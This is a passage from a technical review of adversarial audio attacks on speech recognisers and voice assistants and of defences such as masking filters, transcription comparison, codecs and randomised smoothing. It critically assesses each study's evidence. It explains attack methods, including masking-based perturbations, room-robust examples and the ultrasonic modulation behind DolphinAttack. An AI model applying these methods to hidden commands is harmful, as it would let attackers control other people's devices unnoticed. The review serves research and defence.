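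When people heard single clips, their reports of noise correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.5 for the robust examples, against 0.14 for the masked examples made for files. People noticed the robust versions without hearing the original, so these examples are much weaker evidence for an unnoticed attack, although they come from the same team and use the same kind of masking.

Masking may also work less well in a room than calculated. Qin and colleagues compute the masking thresholds from the clean file. They argue that this is enough because the room multiplies the speech and the perturbation by the same factor at each frequency, if most of the echo's energy arrives within one frame. However, a masker often hides sound at a frequency other than its own, which the room multiplies by a different factor.

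In the earlier example, an 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz hides sounds of up to 57.1 dB at 1,200 Hz. The echo that arrives 2.5 milliseconds late weakens the masker by 6 dB, which lowers this limit to 48.4 dB. It also strengthens an added sound at 1,200 Hz from 57.1 to 60.6 dB. A sound that was just masked in the file is therefore 12 dB above the masking threshold in the room. A different echo could hide the added sound better, so the attacker can't rely on a margin calculated from the file.

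### Results in real rooms

Adversarial audio that works in simulation can fail on real equipment. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their robust examples do not yet work fully over the air. *An Integrated Algorithm* compares simulation with real playback on another recogniser. In simulation, its robust examples had an average WER against the target of 37%, and its robust and masked examples 26%. In a small office, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, the figures were 95% and 97%. The recogniser often transcribed single words of the target, but never the whole sentence in this test. The researchers suspect that their simulation left out relevant effects, such as those of the loudspeaker and microphone.

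In the study's listening test, people called 82% of the original recordings clean, and 36% of the masked examples made to be fed to the recogniser as files. Those masked examples never produced the target transcription in simulated rooms, so the 36% doesn't show how hard it is to hear an attack that works in a room. Of the examples made for playback, people called only 2% clean without masking and 6% with it.

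Yakura and Sakuma had much better results with real playback. They hid "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four-second clips of music, using 615 measured impulse responses in the search. DeepSpeech transcribed the phrase correctly in all ten playbacks through a loudspeaker half a metre away, and in all ten when the clip was broadcast over FM to a portable radio in the same room. This worked for all six combinations of music and phrase.

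The perturbations were loud enough for many listeners to hear something abnormal. At a 100% success rate, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the added sound has nearly as much energy as the music. Accepting a success rate of at least 50% allowed fainter perturbations, with SNRs of 4.2 to 14.6 dB, so the trade-off between success rate and audibility also appears in real playback.

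Using measured impulse responses allowed Yakura and Sakuma to make the perturbation much fainter. For "hello world", their attack also worked without the impulse responses when they added random noise during the search and kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. But the SNR was then about −4 dB, compared with 9.3 and 11.8 dB for the full method. No other partial combination of the three techniques worked.

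The perfect scores may overstate how reliable the examples are because of how the researchers chose them. For each combination they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the faintest that always worked. An example with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of passing all 20 trials, so with many candidates a few such examples could pass by luck. Schönherr and colleagues object that this procedure requires access to the room and that the paper does not test the results in other rooms.

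Yakura and Sakuma's evidence that people could not understand the hidden phrase is stronger. After no listener could write it down, the researchers offered a list of eight phrases. Across the six clips, 104 of the 150 answers were "not sure". Of the 46 that named a phrase, six were right, or 13%, almost exactly the rate for guessing. This partly addresses the objection that writing down words is too hard a test, though listeners who were unsure did not have to guess.

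Szurley and Kolter describe their attack on DeepSpeech as "virtually imperceptible", but they rely on PESQ, a software estimate of speech quality, rather than on listeners. For audio supplied as files, a masking penalty raised the PESQ score from 3.3 to 4.0 while the SNR fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB. They do not give separate scores for the examples optimised for playback, which are the most likely to be audible.

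They also played their examples only in the anechoic chamber, which removes the main difficulty, echoes. Even there, with one loudspeaker at moderate volume, the output was far from the target, with an average WER of at least 300% if the published figures follow the paper's formula. The attack did better when one loudspeaker played the original and another played the perturbation, with the microphone about 15 centimetres away. Three of four trials then produced the exact target with the help of a language model.

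#### Masking on and off in the same room

The best evidence on the trade-off in a real room comes from Schönherr and colleagues, who attacked Kaldi with and without masking thresholds. They computed 20 examples for each setting, removed some that were too loud to play without distortion, and played the rest five times each in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres. Their search used simulated impulse responses of three lengths. Segmental SNR, in the last column, is the SNR averaged over short stretches of the recording.

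| Length of simulated response | Masking thresholds | WER against the target | Examples that reached the exact target | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 samples | No | 42.2% | 5 of 20 | 7.6 dB |
| 512 samples | Yes | 70.0% | 0 of 20 | 11.5 dB |
| 1,024 samples | No | 34.9% | 5 of 20 | 7.7 dB |
| 1,024 samples | Yes | 62.7% | 0 of 20 | 10.4 dB |
| 8,192 samples | No | 33.3% | 2 of 20 | 3.2 dB |
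| 8,192 samples | Yes | 69.6% | 2 of 20 | 5.5 dB |

For every length, the thresholds made the perturbation 2 to 4 dB fainter and raised the WER by about 28 to 36 points. The two masked examples that worked came from a setting with an average segmental SNR of only 5.5 dB, where the added sound has about half the amplitude of the speech. Masking may hide part of that sound. The paper calls the examples inconspicuous but reports no listening test, so the evidence for this is the masking model and samples posted online.

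The researchers point out that an attacker needs only one example that works, not a high average, and can compute many and keep the most reliable. In further tests without masking, one example reached the exact target from outside an office through an open door. In the lecture and meeting rooms, none did when the loudspeaker was under a table.

The two studies got opposite results on whether knowing the room helps. For speech, Schönherr and colleagues got a WER of 42% when they optimised over rooms of all kinds and 65% when they used only rooms like the laboratory. In *An Integrated Algorithm*, narrowing the range of reverberation times to fit the office cut the WER from 95% to 75% and produced the first exact matches, in 8.4% of playbacks. Two of the 50 recordings then worked every time. The recognisers, equipment and rooms all differed, so either result may apply only to its own set-up.

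### A less audible attack that worked better

Protopopov reported in March 2026 that a masking penalty made his attack on wav2vec 2.0 more reliable. He played examples through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop's microphone. Adding the penalty raised the number of playbacks that gave the exact target from none of ten to four of ten, and cut the average word error rate from 44% to 9%. The penalty also raised the share of exact matches when he left out the simulated loudspeaker and microphone (from 0% to 20%) or the random shifts in timing (from 0% to 10%). When he left out the simulated rooms, the attack failed with or without the penalty.

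The masked version was optimised for longer in simulated rooms, which could explain this apparent reversal of the trade-off even if masking itself did not help. The search began without a penalty and raised its weight a step each time the attack worked in every one of more than 700 simulated rooms. The unmasked version is the first one that worked in all of them. The masked version had to do so again after every increase, and took 11.5 hours to compute instead of 1.0.

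A masking penalty can help an imperfect search find a more robust perturbation, but it cannot raise the limit on how robust a perturbation can be, because every perturbation that satisfies the penalty is also available without it. Masking might help by moving the added sound towards the loud parts of the speech, where room noise is less likely to drown it out, but Protopopov did not test this explanation. Running the unmasked search for as many rounds as the masked one would separate the effect of masking from that of extra computation.

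The sample is also small, as each result comes from ten playbacks of the same clip. Even if the playbacks were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as four successes against none about 9% of the time. Protopopov also reports no listening test. His result suggests that some published attacks are louder than they need to be because the search stopped early. This is consistent with the trade-off, which concerns how robust an attack can be at a given level of audibility.

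### Assistants that people use

In most of these experiments, the attacker has full knowledge of a research recogniser. In *KenKu*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) attacked Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa without that knowledge. Their method changes a song to bring its mel-frequency cepstrum closer to that of a spoken command, while a second term in the loss keeps the change small. Because many recognisers use similar features, the same clip can work on several.

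The team played the clips from a laptop to an iPhone in a quiet room of 10 square metres. Across the three assistants, an average of 60% of the ten commands succeeded at 10 centimetres, 50% at 30 centimetres and 16.7% at one metre. A command succeeded if the assistant recognised it within three attempts. The researchers woke the assistants by hand, so the test does not show that a song could activate an idle phone and then give it an order.

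In an online survey, 50 people heard each clip. They called 44% of the altered songs normal, compared with 83% of the untouched ones. They reported noise in 40% of the altered songs and someone talking in 16%. An attack that imitates the features of a spoken command may leave traces of a voice, which could explain the reports of talking. But only 3% of answers gave the hidden command after up to two plays.

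Wu and colleagues also made commands that sound like noise, without a song to cover them. Every command worked on all three assistants at 10 centimetres, and 27% worked at one metre. But about 70% of listeners understood them by the second play, so they are a poor choice for an attacker who wants to hide the words.

These experiments show that assistants sold to the public were vulnerable in 2023, at short range and under favourable conditions. The researchers reported their findings to the companies. They suggest that updates may explain why two older attacks did worse in their tests than in the original papers, so the success rates may not apply to later versions. The team ran the attacks on its own devices, so the results are not evidence of criminal use. Szurley and Kolter note that home devices often combine several microphones and reduce noise before recognition, which they expect would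 severely weaken their own attack.

### Ultrasonic commands

Another way to keep a command from being heard is to play it above the range of human hearing. Schönherr and colleagues describe several such attacks from 2017, including DolphinAttack, which relies on a flaw in microphones. An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the sound pressure s. A real one adds a little of the square:

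output = a · s + b · s²,

where b is much smaller than a. The attacker takes a recording of a spoken command, m(t), and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, the carrier:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(ωt).

Since cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt), the square is

s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(2ωt).

The microphone's filters remove the sound near the carrier frequency and near twice that frequency. What remains is b · ½(1 + m)², which expands to

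b · (½ + m + ½m²).

The constant ½ is a steady voltage and carries no sound. The next term is the command, now at ordinary speech frequencies, and the last is distortion. Keeping m at or below 0.1 limits the distortion to 5% of the command's peak, but makes the recovered command weak compared with the ultrasound that carries it.

For example, if m is a 1,000 Hz tone and the carrier is at 30,000 Hz, the sound in the air has only three frequencies: 29,000, 30,000 and 31,000 Hz. Squaring produces tones at the differences between them, so the microphone records a tone at 1,000 Hz and a weaker one at 2,000 Hz. The ear can also create difference tones, but it responds so weakly to ultrasound in air that a listener normally hears nothing.

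The ultrasound attack exploits a difference between the microphone and the ear, whereas an adversarial example exploits the way the recogniser turns sound into text. A spectrogram of the microphone's recording would show an ordinary spoken command, which the recogniser transcribes correctly. The attack doesn't rely on masking, since the command would be just as inaudible in a silent room, or on the argument that the cochlea works like a short-time Fourier transform (STFT).

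Range is a problem because the recovered command depends on the square of the sound pressure. Moving the source from 10 centimetres to one metre cuts the pressure to about a tenth (by 20 dB) and the recovered command to about a hundredth (by 40 dB). Air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs speech. Playing the signal louder helps only up to a point, because loudspeakers also have a squared response, which can turn part of the signal into an audible voice before it reaches the microphone.

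The attacker also needs suitable equipment near the victim. Schönherr and colleagues note that DolphinAttack requires an ultrasonic transmitter close to the device and must suit the particular microphone. Of the related attacks, one needed hours of recordings to adapt it to the set-up and another needed specially designed loudspeakers. Yakura and Sakuma sent out their examples in music over FM radio, but an attacker cannot put a 30,000 Hz carrier in an ordinary music recording, because a CD-quality file stops at 22,050 Hz.

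## Defence experiments: removing what people cannot hear

If an attack depends on sound that people cannot hear, removing that sound before it reaches the recogniser should stop the attack or force the attacker to add something audible. Defences that do this therefore also test whether the attack depends on inaudible sound. But nearly any processing disturbs a carefully computed perturbation, so stopping an attacker who does not know about the defence proves little. An informed attacker includes the defence in the calculation and searches for a perturbation that still works.

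### A recogniser that receives only audible sound

The most direct test is *Dompteur*, by a team that includes Schönherr. The researchers added two filters to Kaldi, the toolkit that Schönherr and colleagues had attacked earlier. The masking filter compares each value S(t, k) of the short-time Fourier transform (STFT) with the hearing threshold H(t, k) for the same frame and frequency:

keep S(t, k) if its level is above H(t, k) + margin; otherwise set it to 0.

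With a margin of 0 dB, one filter deletes sounds that a masking model predicts people cannot hear. A positive margin also deletes some audible sounds. The other filter keeps only frequencies from 200 to 7,000 Hz, because the rest contribute little to speech. The researchers then trained Kaldi from scratch on about 81 hours of filtered speech, so that it learned to recognise speech without the deleted sounds.

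Even in principle, the masking filter cannot remove every inaudible change. Suppose a voice has a component at 80 dB and the attacker adds one at 60 dB at the same frequency. The voice masks the addition, but the filter receives only their sum, which lies between 79.1 and 80.8 dB. The filter keeps this sum, including the attacker's change, because it is well above the threshold. The filter removes sound between the audible parts of the speech, but an attacker can still slightly change the audible parts.

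### How much Kaldi used inaudible sound

On 333 test sentences, unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate (WER) of 5.90%. When the researchers deleted the inaudible parts of the same sentences, the WER rose to 8.74%, which suggests that Kaldi had been using those parts.

But Kaldi had never been trained on spectrograms full of gaps, and the gaps themselves could cause errors. A version trained on masked speech, without the frequency limit, had a WER of 6.50% on masked speech. Deleting the inaudible sound therefore added only about 0.6 percentage points to the WER when the recogniser had been trained without that sound. The other 2.2 points of the increase for unmodified Kaldi reflect how it was trained. Whether unmodified Kaldi relied on the inaudible sound or just handled the gaps badly, its output depended on sound that listeners would not miss.

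Retraining largely removed this dependence. The version with both filters had a WER of 6.10% on masked speech and 6.33% when the researchers switched off the masking filter. The frequency limit alone lowered Kaldi's WER to 5.55%. Each training figure is the best of three attempts, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may be due to chance.

### Attacks through the filters

The researchers attacked 50 recordings of about five seconds each, always with the target "send secret financial report". Schönherr's original masked attack never worked on the filtered recogniser. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filters and no limit on loudness. For each recording, the table includes only the least noisy success from four versions of the search.

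| Recogniser under attack | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, no masking in the attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Unmodified Kaldi, masking in the attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, margin 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Filtered, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
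| Filtered, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

At a margin of 0 dB, which deletes only inaudible sound, every attack still succeeded, so Kaldi can also be fooled through audible frequencies and moments. The perturbations were 5.3 dB stronger than those of the masked attack on unmodified Kaldi, which shows that the filter made them harder to hide. Inaudible sound helps explain why an attack can be quiet, but it explains much less about why the recogniser is vulnerable.

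Attacks became rare only at margins that also delete sound people can hear, so those rows provide little evidence about inaudible sound. Accuracy also fell. At 14 dB, the WER on ordinary speech was 7.83%, about a third higher than for unmodified Kaldi. Zero successes in 50 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of about 6%, and the researchers warn that attacks using other recordings or targets might still succeed.

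The paper's headline result is that the defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise. This is the difference between the average signal-to-noise ratios of the 37 masked attacks that worked on unmodified Kaldi (8.71 dB) and the only two attacks that worked at a margin of 12 dB (−15.62 dB). The estimate at the 6 dB margin is more reliable because 46 attacks succeeded there. At that margin, attackers had to add 13.4 dB more noise, which is still a large increase. The perturbation then has about three times the energy of the speech in a typical short frame.

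The defence worked less well for other sounds. When the attacker started from music, all 50 attacks succeeded at a margin of 0 dB, with an average segmental SNR of 26.4 dB. The unmasked attack on unmodified Kaldi needed slightly more noise, with an SNR of 23.3 dB. The frequency limit also did little by itself, because the attacker moved the perturbation into the frequencies that remained. With the masking filter off and only 300 to 3,000 Hz left, 11 of 20 attacks succeeded, with about as much noise as for wider bands.

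#### What 355 listeners heard

The team also recruited 355 people online for a MUSHRA test of sound quality. Two recordings each of speech, music and birdsong came in six versions: the original, a deliberately noisy one, a masked attack on unmodified Kaldi, and attacks on the filtered recogniser at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. For the strongest filter, the researchers chose examples with as little noise as possible, which favoured the attacker.

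The version people heard accounted for 76.5% of the variation in their ratings. The researchers conclude that listeners can easily tell attacks on the filtered recogniser from the originals and from attacks on unmodified Kaldi. That figure is a poor measure of the filter's effect because it includes the gap between the clean original and the deliberately noisy version, which would be large with any defence. Listeners also had the original for comparison, so the ratings do not show how many people would notice an attack at a margin of 0 dB if they heard it alone.

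### Patterns that people do not use

*Dompteur* draws on an explanation of adversarial images by Ilyas and colleagues. In their account, a network is trained to predict the right label, so it learns any pattern that helps, whether or not people use it. Some of these patterns, which the paper calls brittle features, predict the label very well but are unrecognisable to people. An attacker can change them without changing the patterns people rely on.

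In speech, a brittle feature could be faint sound that the voice masks, or a small difference in audible sound that listeners ignore, such as a slight shift in the balance between two frequency bands. The masking filter removes only the faint sound. The 50 successes at a margin of 0 dB suggest that audible features are enough for an attacker who accepts some extra noise.

An attack can work without adding any sound. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues made each mel band slightly stronger or weaker by a fixed factor throughout a clip, like a finely adjusted tone control. These changes sharply reduced the accuracy of two kinds of classifier, including on spoken commands. For commands and everyday sounds, they reduced accuracy more than random changes of the same size. A filter that removes inaudible sound would have almost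 no effect on such an attack. Dettmer and colleagues judge that small changes are not easy to notice, but they have not tested this on listeners.

Brittle features do not fully explain these examples. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, ran recognisers at different numerical precisions, which changes how the software rounds its calculations. For one recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0, switching from 32-bit numbers to a 16-bit format left the WER on clean speech at about 2%. All 100 examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method produced the exact target at 32 bits, but 83 no longer did after the switch. Most of the attacker's words still survived the switch, with a WER against the target of only 26%. Rounding hardly affects which patterns the network uses, so the 83 examples must lie very close to the boundary between two transcriptions, as one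 would expect from a search for the faintest perturbation that works.

### MP3, rebuilt speech and models of the auditory system

MP3 encoding seems a natural defence because it also relies on a masking model, though Carlini and Wagner showed that a stronger perturbation can survive it. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests MP3 on small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, using attacks that aim only to cause errors. It also tests neural codecs such as EnCodec, which compress sound by turning each frame into a list of numbers, replacing that list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then encoding the remaining error with another codebook, and so on.

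The table gives the WER against the words actually spoken. The cap was 60 dB below the recording's peak for the uninformed attacks and 40 dB below it for the informed ones.

| Defence | Whisper, uninformed | wav2vec 2.0, uninformed | Whisper, informed | wav2vec 2.0, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 104.7% | 24.2% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 10.0% |

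MP3 compression halved Whisper's errors when the attacker did not know about it, but gave no protection against an informed attacker. For wav2vec 2.0, the compression did more harm than the uninformed attack. The researchers compressed the audio to only 8 kilobits a second, which audibly damages speech. The compressed speech scored 1.5 on PESQ, the software estimate of quality, compared with 4.6 for an exact copy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing only inaudible sound.

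An attack on undefended Whisper can be very faint if it only has to cause errors. A perturbation capped at 60 dB below the recording's peak raised the WER from 5.3% to 38.5%, though ordinary room noise would probably cover it. Random noise with the same cap had no effect.

EnCodec's good results against informed attackers are partly due to a weakness in the attack. Choosing the nearest codebook entry is a form of rounding, and a small change in the input usually leaves the choice the same, so the attacker cannot calculate which changes would help. The informed attack in the table works around this by treating the codec as if it changed nothing. When Prescott and colleagues instead used a smooth approximation of the rounding during the search, the attack caused substantially more errors, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based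 LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that EnCodec stopped nearly all of its attacks on an audio language model, but warns that informed attackers could adapt.

#### Comparing two transcriptions

*WaveGuard* detects attacks by transcribing a recording twice, once as received and once after processing, and raising an alarm if the texts differ too much. Clean speech usually gives the same text both times. The researchers tried five kinds of processing. Two of them rebuild the speech from a compact description. One uses a mel spectrogram, and the other, linear predictive coding (LPC), uses a simple model of the vocal tract.

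| Processing | Accuracy on Qin's masked examples, uninformed | Peak level at which an informed attack defeats detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −45 dB |
| Weakening low and high frequencies | 100% | −44 dB |
| Rounding each sample to 6 bits | 99% | −37 dB |
| Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it | 100% | −33 dB |
| Rebuilding with LPC | 100% | −17 dB |
| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | 100% | −15 dB |

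The last column uses Carlini and Wagner's measure and comes from attacks on DeepSpeech. Its first row shows the perturbation level that fools the recogniser without any defence. Every kind of processing worked almost perfectly against uninformed attackers, including simple rounding, which uses no model of hearing. Against informed attackers, weakening the outer frequencies barely raised the level needed, while rebuilding the audio from a mel spectrogram raised the perturbation's peak to 18% of the speech's peak.

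The researchers attribute the strength of the two rebuilding methods to their basis in perception, but both methods also change sound that people hear. LPC replaces the vibration of the voice with random noise, much as in a whisper, and the mel method has to estimate the phase, which the spectrogram omits. DeepSpeech already works from mel features, so reducing the speech to a mel spectrogram cannot by itself remove what causes the recognition errors. The distortion from rebuilding the sound probably explains much of the methods' strength.

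#### Imitating the brain

The wake-word detector of Kavalerov and colleagues uses filters modelled on the auditory cortex, which makes it closer to human hearing than any of these. The attacks on it were informed, because the attacker could calculate through the filters. The noise that worked against this network pulsed, whereas the noise that worked against the ordinary network was steadier. This fits the idea that the filters respond to the changing patterns of speech and ignore constant noise. At one false alarm every ten hours, the detector missed slightly more wake words than the ordinary network (10% compared with 7%), but the two were equal at one false alarm an hour. All the noise in the experiment was audible, so it did not test whether the filters would stop an attack that people do not hear.

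### Defences for current systems

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that Whisper remains highly vulnerable and that most defences assume the attacker adds a perturbation to the waveform. The paper instead explores attacks through voice conversion, which resynthesises speech in another voice. Like the tone-control attack, these attacks could leave no separate sound for a defence to remove.

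Pizarro and colleagues use the effect of numerical precision as a defence. Their system chooses the precision at random or compares transcriptions made at several precisions. Informed attackers defeated it every time by adding only 1 to 2 dB more noise. The researchers then combined this defence with a detector that measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each part of its output. Attackers still evaded detection, but the segmental SNR fell from about 19 or 20 dB to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB.

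This resembles the result for the masking filter with a large margin, although the combined defence does not model hearing. A defence that does not remove inaudible sound can therefore still make an attack audible by giving the attacker more conditions to satisfy. The size of the increase is uncertain because the informed attacks ran for 1,000 rounds and the original ones for 4,000, and a longer search might find fainter perturbations.

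Another approach leaves the inaudible sound in place and trains the network to ignore it. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) worked with a spoken-dialogue system that listens and talks at the same time. The attacker had to keep the perturbation below the masking threshold at every frame and frequency, a stricter limit than the penalties in earlier attacks. The undefended system still gave the attacker's chosen kind of reply in 91.7% of trials.

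That result suggests that an attack can succeed almost entirely below the modelled threshold, which the earlier experiments on recognisers had not established. It does not prove that people hear nothing, because the researchers report no listening test of the attacks. A language model judged the replies by their meaning, which is a looser standard than exact transcription.

During training, the researchers added random noise shaped to follow the masking threshold, and added more noise to the system's internal representation of the sound. They also penalised the system whenever the noise changed its response. Informed attacks then succeeded in 8.3% of trials. Leaving out the masking-shaped noise raised the success rate to 14.9%, so the model of hearing helped, but most of the protection remained without it. With ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples, the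 rate was 19.4%. All the attacks stayed at or below the masking threshold, so the experiment does not show how loud an attack would have to be to defeat the defence.

### What a guarantee covers

Every result so far depends on how good the attack was. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The usual method, randomised smoothing, adds fresh random noise to many copies of a clip, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. A small perturbation barely changes the mixture of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ at each sample and the winning answer's share is at least p, the answer is safe from every perturbation with

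√(Σδᵢ²) < σ · z(p),

where z is the inverse of the bell-curve function, as in the calculation of d′.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied this to one-second recordings of spoken keywords. About 92% of the clips received the correct answer and a certificate. With the faintest noise, the typical certificate covered only perturbations at least 84 dB below the speech, and with the loudest noise, only those at least 66 dB below it. If the speech were at 60 dB, even the louder of these perturbations would be at −6 dB, which almost nobody could hear in a silent room.

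Louder noise would give a larger guarantee. The researchers used 10,000 copies of each clip, and at their confidence level even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a z of 3.2. Their median certificates are all almost exactly 3.2σ, so the vote on a typical clip was unanimous and the noise level limited the guarantee.

But the noise soon becomes impractically loud. Over one second (16,000 samples), its total size is √16,000 · σ, or about 126σ, which is 32 dB more than the 3.2σ that the certificate covers. The defender would have to add noise slightly stronger than the speech to guarantee safety from a perturbation 31 dB below the speech. For a five-second clip, the gap grows to 39 dB. The same factor of 126 made an aligned perturbation much more effective than random noise in the toy model.

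The certificate also covers only changes to the representation that receives the noise. For everyday sounds, Park and colleagues certified 68.4% of clips when they added noise to the mel features and 65.5% when they added it to the waveform. The feature certificate covers changes in the features up to a limit, and a faint sound can change logarithmic features a good deal, so the higher figure is not evidence of better protection against added sound.

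Full transcription is harder to certify than a choice among a few keywords. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 copies of a recording with noise 15 dB below the speech typically produced 100 different transcriptions, so no sentence had a majority. They therefore chose each word by a vote across the copies. For one recogniser, their stronger noise raised the WER from 9.7% to 63%, but training on noisy speech and voting among 16 copies reduced it to 12%. Attackers who knew about the defence then needed perturbations about ten times as large to obtain even part of the target sentence. This protection is useful, but it works by covering the perturbation with noise, and the evidence for it comes from tests against attacks that could improve.

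Shamsaie and Modarressi also certify a version of their dialogue system by adding noise to its internal representation. Based on an estimate of how strongly the system's encoder responds to small changes in sound, the certificate covers only perturbations at least about 26 dB below the masking threshold. Their attacks are louder, between 20 dB below the threshold and the threshold itself, so the certificate covers none of them.
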